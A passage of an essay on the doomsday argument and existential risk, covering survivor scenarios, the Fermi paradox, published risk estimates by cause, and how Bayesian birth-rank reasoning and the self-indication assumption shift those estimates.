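Nielsen's point that a fall in births postpones doomsday matters much more if most disasters leave survivors. Suppose a war kills 99% of today's 8.2 billion people, as in Parfit's example. If the 82 million survivors have 25 babies a year for every thousand people, about 2 million babies will be born each year. Another 100 billion births would then take about 50,000 years, compared with Poundstone's 760. If the war comes fifty years from now, about 6.5 billion of those births will already have happened, and the remaining 93.5 billion will take nearly 47,000 years.

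Gott's formula gives a 50% chance of reaching that total with or without the war. The calculation is therefore compatible with a catastrophe this century followed by a long, thinly populated future. A StoryGraph reviewer who posts as lahosken reads it this way, expecting people in 800 years to live roughly as they did 800 years ago. However, the formula only allows for such a decline and doesn't predict it.

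A peaceful fall in births has the same effect only if the fall eventually stops. Many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. If women everywhere settled at an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about 30% smaller than the last, and only about 12 billion more people would be born before humanity died out.

Willard Wells, a physicist whose ideas appear in Poundstone's book, argues that people will soon have the technology to wipe themselves out, and that a cataclysm that destroyed civilisation could save the species by destroying this technology too. Popescu (2009), in *Apocalypse When?*, reports a talk in which Wells said that a near-extinction "may be doomsday for 4 billion people" but would "probably rescue our species from extinction". Wells put the odds of long-term survival at 7 to 3.

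Wells also gave humanity a half-life of 8.6 billion "people-centuries", the number of people multiplied by the centuries they live through. That would be about 105 years at today's population, but more than 10,000 years with 82 million people. His fairly optimistic odds make more sense if he expected the crash to come before the extinction.

Some evidence supports him. Early humans survived ice ages and volcanic eruptions for hundreds of thousands of years with small populations and stone tools, so natural disasters don't necessarily wipe out a small population. But the survivors of a modern collapse would have libraries, scrap metal and perhaps some leftover warheads. If they rebuilt in a thousand years, they would face the same dangers again, and Wells's argument would hold only if another cataclysm followed. Jake Whitehill, a graduate student in the audience, told Popescu that nothing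 in the talk was "remotely provable".

### The silence of the sky

Fermi is better known for a question he asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950: if there are so many stars, where is everybody? Urbanomic's *X-Risk* says he and his colleagues had been joking about a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for the theft of New York's public trash cans.

In his FAQ for *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone counts the apparent absence of aliens among "perhaps the most significant applications" of doomsday reasoning. The link is the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. In its simplest form, it multiplies the rate at which they appear by how long they last. If one appears every thousand years and lasts a million, there should be about a thousand at any time. If each lasts only 500 years, there will usually be none. Leon calls the question of how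 long they last "the doomsday argument by another name". On this reading, we detect no aliens because technological civilisations tend not to last, and ours probably won't either.

The main reply is that the silence could equally arise because life almost never begins, or almost never becomes intelligent. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation. Scientists' estimates of how easily life begins differ by many powers of ten. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord included this uncertainty, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, the silence is no surprise and isn't a bad sign for our future.

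Bostrom said in 2008 that he hoped Mars was lifeless. If life had begun separately on two neighbouring planets, it would probably be common, and whatever stops civilisations from becoming detectable across the galaxy would be more likely to be something we have yet to face.

Even if civilisations are short-lived, their species may outlast them. A species that had bombed itself back to farming would be as quiet as an extinct one, so the silence is no more evidence for extinction than for Wells's future. Superintelligent AI is a poor explanation for the silence, because a machine that destroyed its makers and then spread through space should be easier to spot than they were.

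## How estimates of risk combine with the doomsday argument

Unlike Gott's formula, Brandon Carter and John Leslie's version of the doomsday argument depends on how dangerous these threats are. The doomsday shift is the amount by which our birth rank raises the estimated chance of early extinction.

### Leslie, Rees and Bostrom

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" based only on the dangers themselves. These included war, disease, pollution and computers. Computers already helped to control nuclear weapons, and some AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced us all. The doomsday argument then persuaded him to raise his estimate to 40%.

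Leslie's book *The End of the World*, published a month later, is slightly more hopeful. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, quotes Leslie's chance of surviving the five centuries as "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie assessed the dangers one by one and then, instead of combining them mathematically, just told readers what he felt inclined to say. In *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), the philosopher Quentin Smith notes that Leslie later told him privately that the remaining 30% already included the doomsday argument. Anyone who uses 30% as the starting point for a doomsday calculation therefore counts birth rank twice.

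The astronomer Martin Rees was gloomier. Bostrom reports in *The Future of Humanity* that Rees put our odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. But Rees's own sentence, in his 2003 book on the subject, is about "our present civilisation on Earth", which could collapse and still leave a great many people alive.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wrote that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline, although his later summary of the paper adds "in this century". His definition of existential disaster also covers events that leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. So the three men were estimating different things over different periods. If the risk were constant, Leslie's 30% over five centuries would be about 7% per century.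 Bostrom also warns of publication bias, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

On page 273 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone writes that Bostrom puts the probability of long-term survival at "a similar three in four". "Similar" probably refers to Leslie's 70%, although Wells's odds of 7 to 3 would fit just as well. Three in four is the most optimistic reading of Bostrom's paper, which gives 25% as the minimum chance of disaster. Poundstone adds that Bostrom "does not believe a doomsday shift is justified". If Poundstone is comparing Bostrom with Leslie, the similarity is a coincidence, because Leslie's figure includes the shift and would have been 95% without it.

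### Estimates by cause

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and for almost two decades it was the best-known academic center for this kind of work. Its researchers studied the dangers of AI and engineered disease, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

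The Future of Life Institute, which funds safety research and campaigns, has outlasted it. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In October 2025 it organised a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

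In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, then at the Oxford institute, estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6, with more than half of that from AI. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, all natural disasters together at 1 in 10,000, and unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30.

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, debated 80 experts. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000.

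| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Median expert: extinction | Median superforecaster: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The superforecasters' record may be a reason to prefer their estimates, though they badly underestimated progress in AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%, and an AI did so in July 2025. This doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, as the institute found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about the long-term risks.

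Other recent estimates are for AI alone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. All of these estimates are guesses, but like Ord's, they put AI ahead of nuclear war.

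### The doomsday shift

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom works through the shift with two possible futures. In one there will be 200 billion human births in total, and in the other 200 trillion. Suppose that evidence about the threats gives the small total a prior probability of 5%. Under self-sampling, every birth rank up to the total is equally likely. The chance of having any particular rank is then 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so our rank is 1,000 times more likely if humanity ends early. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

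P(small total, given our rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95 ≈ 98%

It makes no difference whether we use Bostrom's figure of 60 billion past births or Poundstone's 100 billion, because both fit inside either total.

Bostrom compares this to drawing a ball from an urn. Mr Simpson has two urns, one with ten numbered balls and the other with a million. He picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. He should now be 99.999% sure that he picked the urn with ten balls. Nobody disputes this, but Simpson could have worked out how likely each number was before looking at the ball. It is hard to describe a similar moment for birth rank, when someone knows all about nuclear weapons and viruses but has no idea how many people came before them. Bostrom thinks anyone who rejects the doomsday argument can reasonably cite this difference.

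If the calculation is right, it removes most of the disagreement among the forecasters. The superforecasters' prior of 1% becomes 91%, and a prior of 25% becomes 99.7%. Only someone whose initial estimate of the risk was about 0.1% or less would still think a long future at least as likely as not.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the number of births in the alternative future. With 2 trillion instead of 200 trillion, 5% would rise only to 34%. Leslie stopped at a similar figure, 30%, but according to Smith this was because he thought the universe might well be indeterministic, meaning that the present doesn't fix the future. The total number of humans might then not be settled yet, which makes it harder to treat ourselves as a random draw from all of them. Bostrom doesn't accept that indeterminism weakens the argument.

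### Which threat gains most

Suppose the 5% consists of three percentage points for AI, one for a pandemic and one for nuclear war, and that each would end humanity at 200 billion births. The calculation multiplies all three risks by the same amount, raising AI to 59% and the others to about 20% each, so AI remains three times as likely as either of them. The doomsday argument can make all these threats look far more likely, but deciding which to worry about most still requires evidence about the threats themselves.

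Differences in timing hardly change this. A disaster next year would end the count at about 100 billion births, which makes our birth rank twice as likely as a total of 200 billion would. Among causes that would end the count within that range, the shift can therefore raise the probability of one relative to another by a factor of two at most. But if a nuclear war left survivors whose descendants eventually brought the total to 200 trillion, the shift would lower the probability we assign to that war.

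AI could also be an exception, since it might replace us with other minds. If machine minds belong in the reference class, and an AI takeover would produce enough of them to bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion, our early place among observers would be just as surprising after a takeover as in a long human future. The doomsday argument would then not raise the probability of an AI takeover.

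| Outcome | Prior | After the shift, if only humans count | After the shift, if machine minds count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3% | 59% | 0.14% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 20% | 48% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 20% | 48% |
| Long human future | 95% | 2% | 5% |

In the last column, extinction still has a probability of more than 95%, but the chance of an AI takeover has fallen from 59% to about one in 700, solely because of a decision about whom to count. The result also requires the machines to be numerous and conscious. A single paperclip-maker would add only one observer, and Leslie thought it far from clear that computers, however clever, would ever be conscious.

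Leslie suggested that not much depends on the reference class, because people were very unlikely to move human thought into machines they would call human in the next few centuries. Bostrom replied that many who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie also thought we could choose the class to suit the question. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans could count only them, and someone else could include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence.

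Bostrom objects that being free to choose the reference class allows absurd predictions. If you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you are extremely early in the class unless the world ends very soon, which makes a very early end seem likely. Leslie answered that the result isn't alarming, because the prior probability of the world ending in the week you were born is tiny. But the prior is supposed to come from evidence about the threats, so we can't adjust it whenever we change the class. Bostrom imagines someone who gives extinction before 2100 a 25% chance. Starting from that same 25%, they would get one answer if they counted all humans and another if they counted only humans who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA.

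On page 262 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone calls the singularity "a boundary of the reference class", in effect choosing the column where only humans count. Anything beyond the boundary is outside the class, so an AI takeover, a war or a happy transformation into something no longer human would each end the count. Suppose such a transformation and extinction each have a prior of 5%, both at 200 billion births, with 90% left for a long human future. After the shift, the first two have a probability of nearly 50% each. Someone who accepts the whole argument could then conclude that our kind of observer will soon disappear, but would not know whether this is bad news, because the two outcomes are equally likely.

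### The self-indication assumption

The best-known way to resist the shift is to say that it leaves out a piece of evidence, the fact that we exist. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that if there will be many people, there are more chances for you to be one of them. Finding that you exist should therefore make you favour a large total, in proportion to its size. This is the self-indication assumption. Each prior now gets multiplied by the number of people and then by the chance of having our particular birth rank:

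- **Small total:** 0.05 × 200 billion × 1/(200 billion) = 0.05
- **Large total:** 0.95 × 200 trillion × 1/(200 trillion) = 0.95

The 5% is back where it started. So are the three points for AI, and they stay there whether or not machine minds count.

Olum, a physicist, supports this with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she picks ten volunteers at random and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, she picks a thousand and uses rooms 1 to 1,000. If she picks you, tails is 100 times more likely than heads, because she picks 100 times as many people after tails. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads and tails become equally likely again. The doomsday reasoning would be right only if she had been certain to pick you however the coin landed. Olum sees no reason to think the universe was certain to produce you in particular.

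Bostrom answers with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates they consider equally plausible. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a universe with a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. The self-indication assumption seems to imply that the philosopher is right, but few people are willing to accept that conclusion.

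Doomsday reasoning has consequences that are at least as strange. Olum describes one that Bostrom himself had pointed out. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. We make a firm plan to colonise space if it explodes and to stay at home if it doesn't. An explosion would then lead to an enormous number of future people and make our birth rank very surprising. With the two totals used above, the shift cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to less than 1%. This seems worse than the wild overconfidence of the philosopher in Bostrom's story, because a plan made on Earth seems to make a distant star less likely to explode, even if the star's fate was settled before anyone made the plan.

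Bostrom rejects the shift without accepting the self-indication assumption. He thinks the reasoning behind the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but that our situation doesn't meet the conditions for using it, chiefly because the result depends too much on the choice of reference class. In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds this unconvincing, since anyone who learns from frequencies has to choose a class of similar cases. His own objection to the doomsday argument is that you already know you occupy a place in history that exactly one observer would occupy whether humanity ended early or late. Once you take this into account, he argues, your birth rank gives you no further evidence about how long humanity will last.

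### Whether there is any point in trying

In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that a risk of 98% could make efforts to reduce the threats seem more urgent, though it sounds like a reason to give up. Any success would lower the prior and therefore the final probability. In the example above, cutting the prior from 5% to 0.1% lowers the risk of early extinction from 98% to 50%. If birth rank were ignored, the same work would lower the risk by only about five percentage points.

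This is correct, but it assumes that the work has succeeded. Olum asks whether a gambler who will spend her winnings on space colonies should expect fair dice to fall badly for her. Doomsday reasoning implies that she should, and the same applies to safety research. Suppose a project has, on ordinary evidence, an even chance of removing the whole 5% risk. Success would guarantee 200 trillion births, so the shift lowers the probability of success to about 2%. A believer in the shift would therefore expect the project to fail, but it would still be worth doing, because it would raise humanity's chance of a long future from just under 2% to just under 4%.

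A version of the argument from Mogensen comes closer to fatalism. Suppose we live in the dangerous period that decides whether humanity survives. If humanity then lasts a very long time, the people alive now will have been among the most important who ever lived, because so much depended on what they did. Mogensen supposes that the period contains 10 billion people. They would be 10% of everyone who ever lives if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Being among the most important 10% is much less surprising than being among the most important 0.01%, and the same factor of 1,000 again raises a 5% risk to 98%. He thinks this argument survives the objection that defeats the original one. We can avoid its conclusion only by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

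Leslie hoped the doomsday argument would make people more willing to support nuclear disarmament, watch for asteroids and take care with high-energy physics experiments, and he never thought it was a reason to give up. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) still held that our chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", and that we should work to make them as high as possible.

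Poundstone ends *The Doomsday Calculation* by writing that a long human future is "not an impossible goal", but that we may have to earn it by being "smarter, wiser, kinder, more careful—and luckier" than we have ever had to be. He advises anyone hoping to defy the odds to "never deny the odds".
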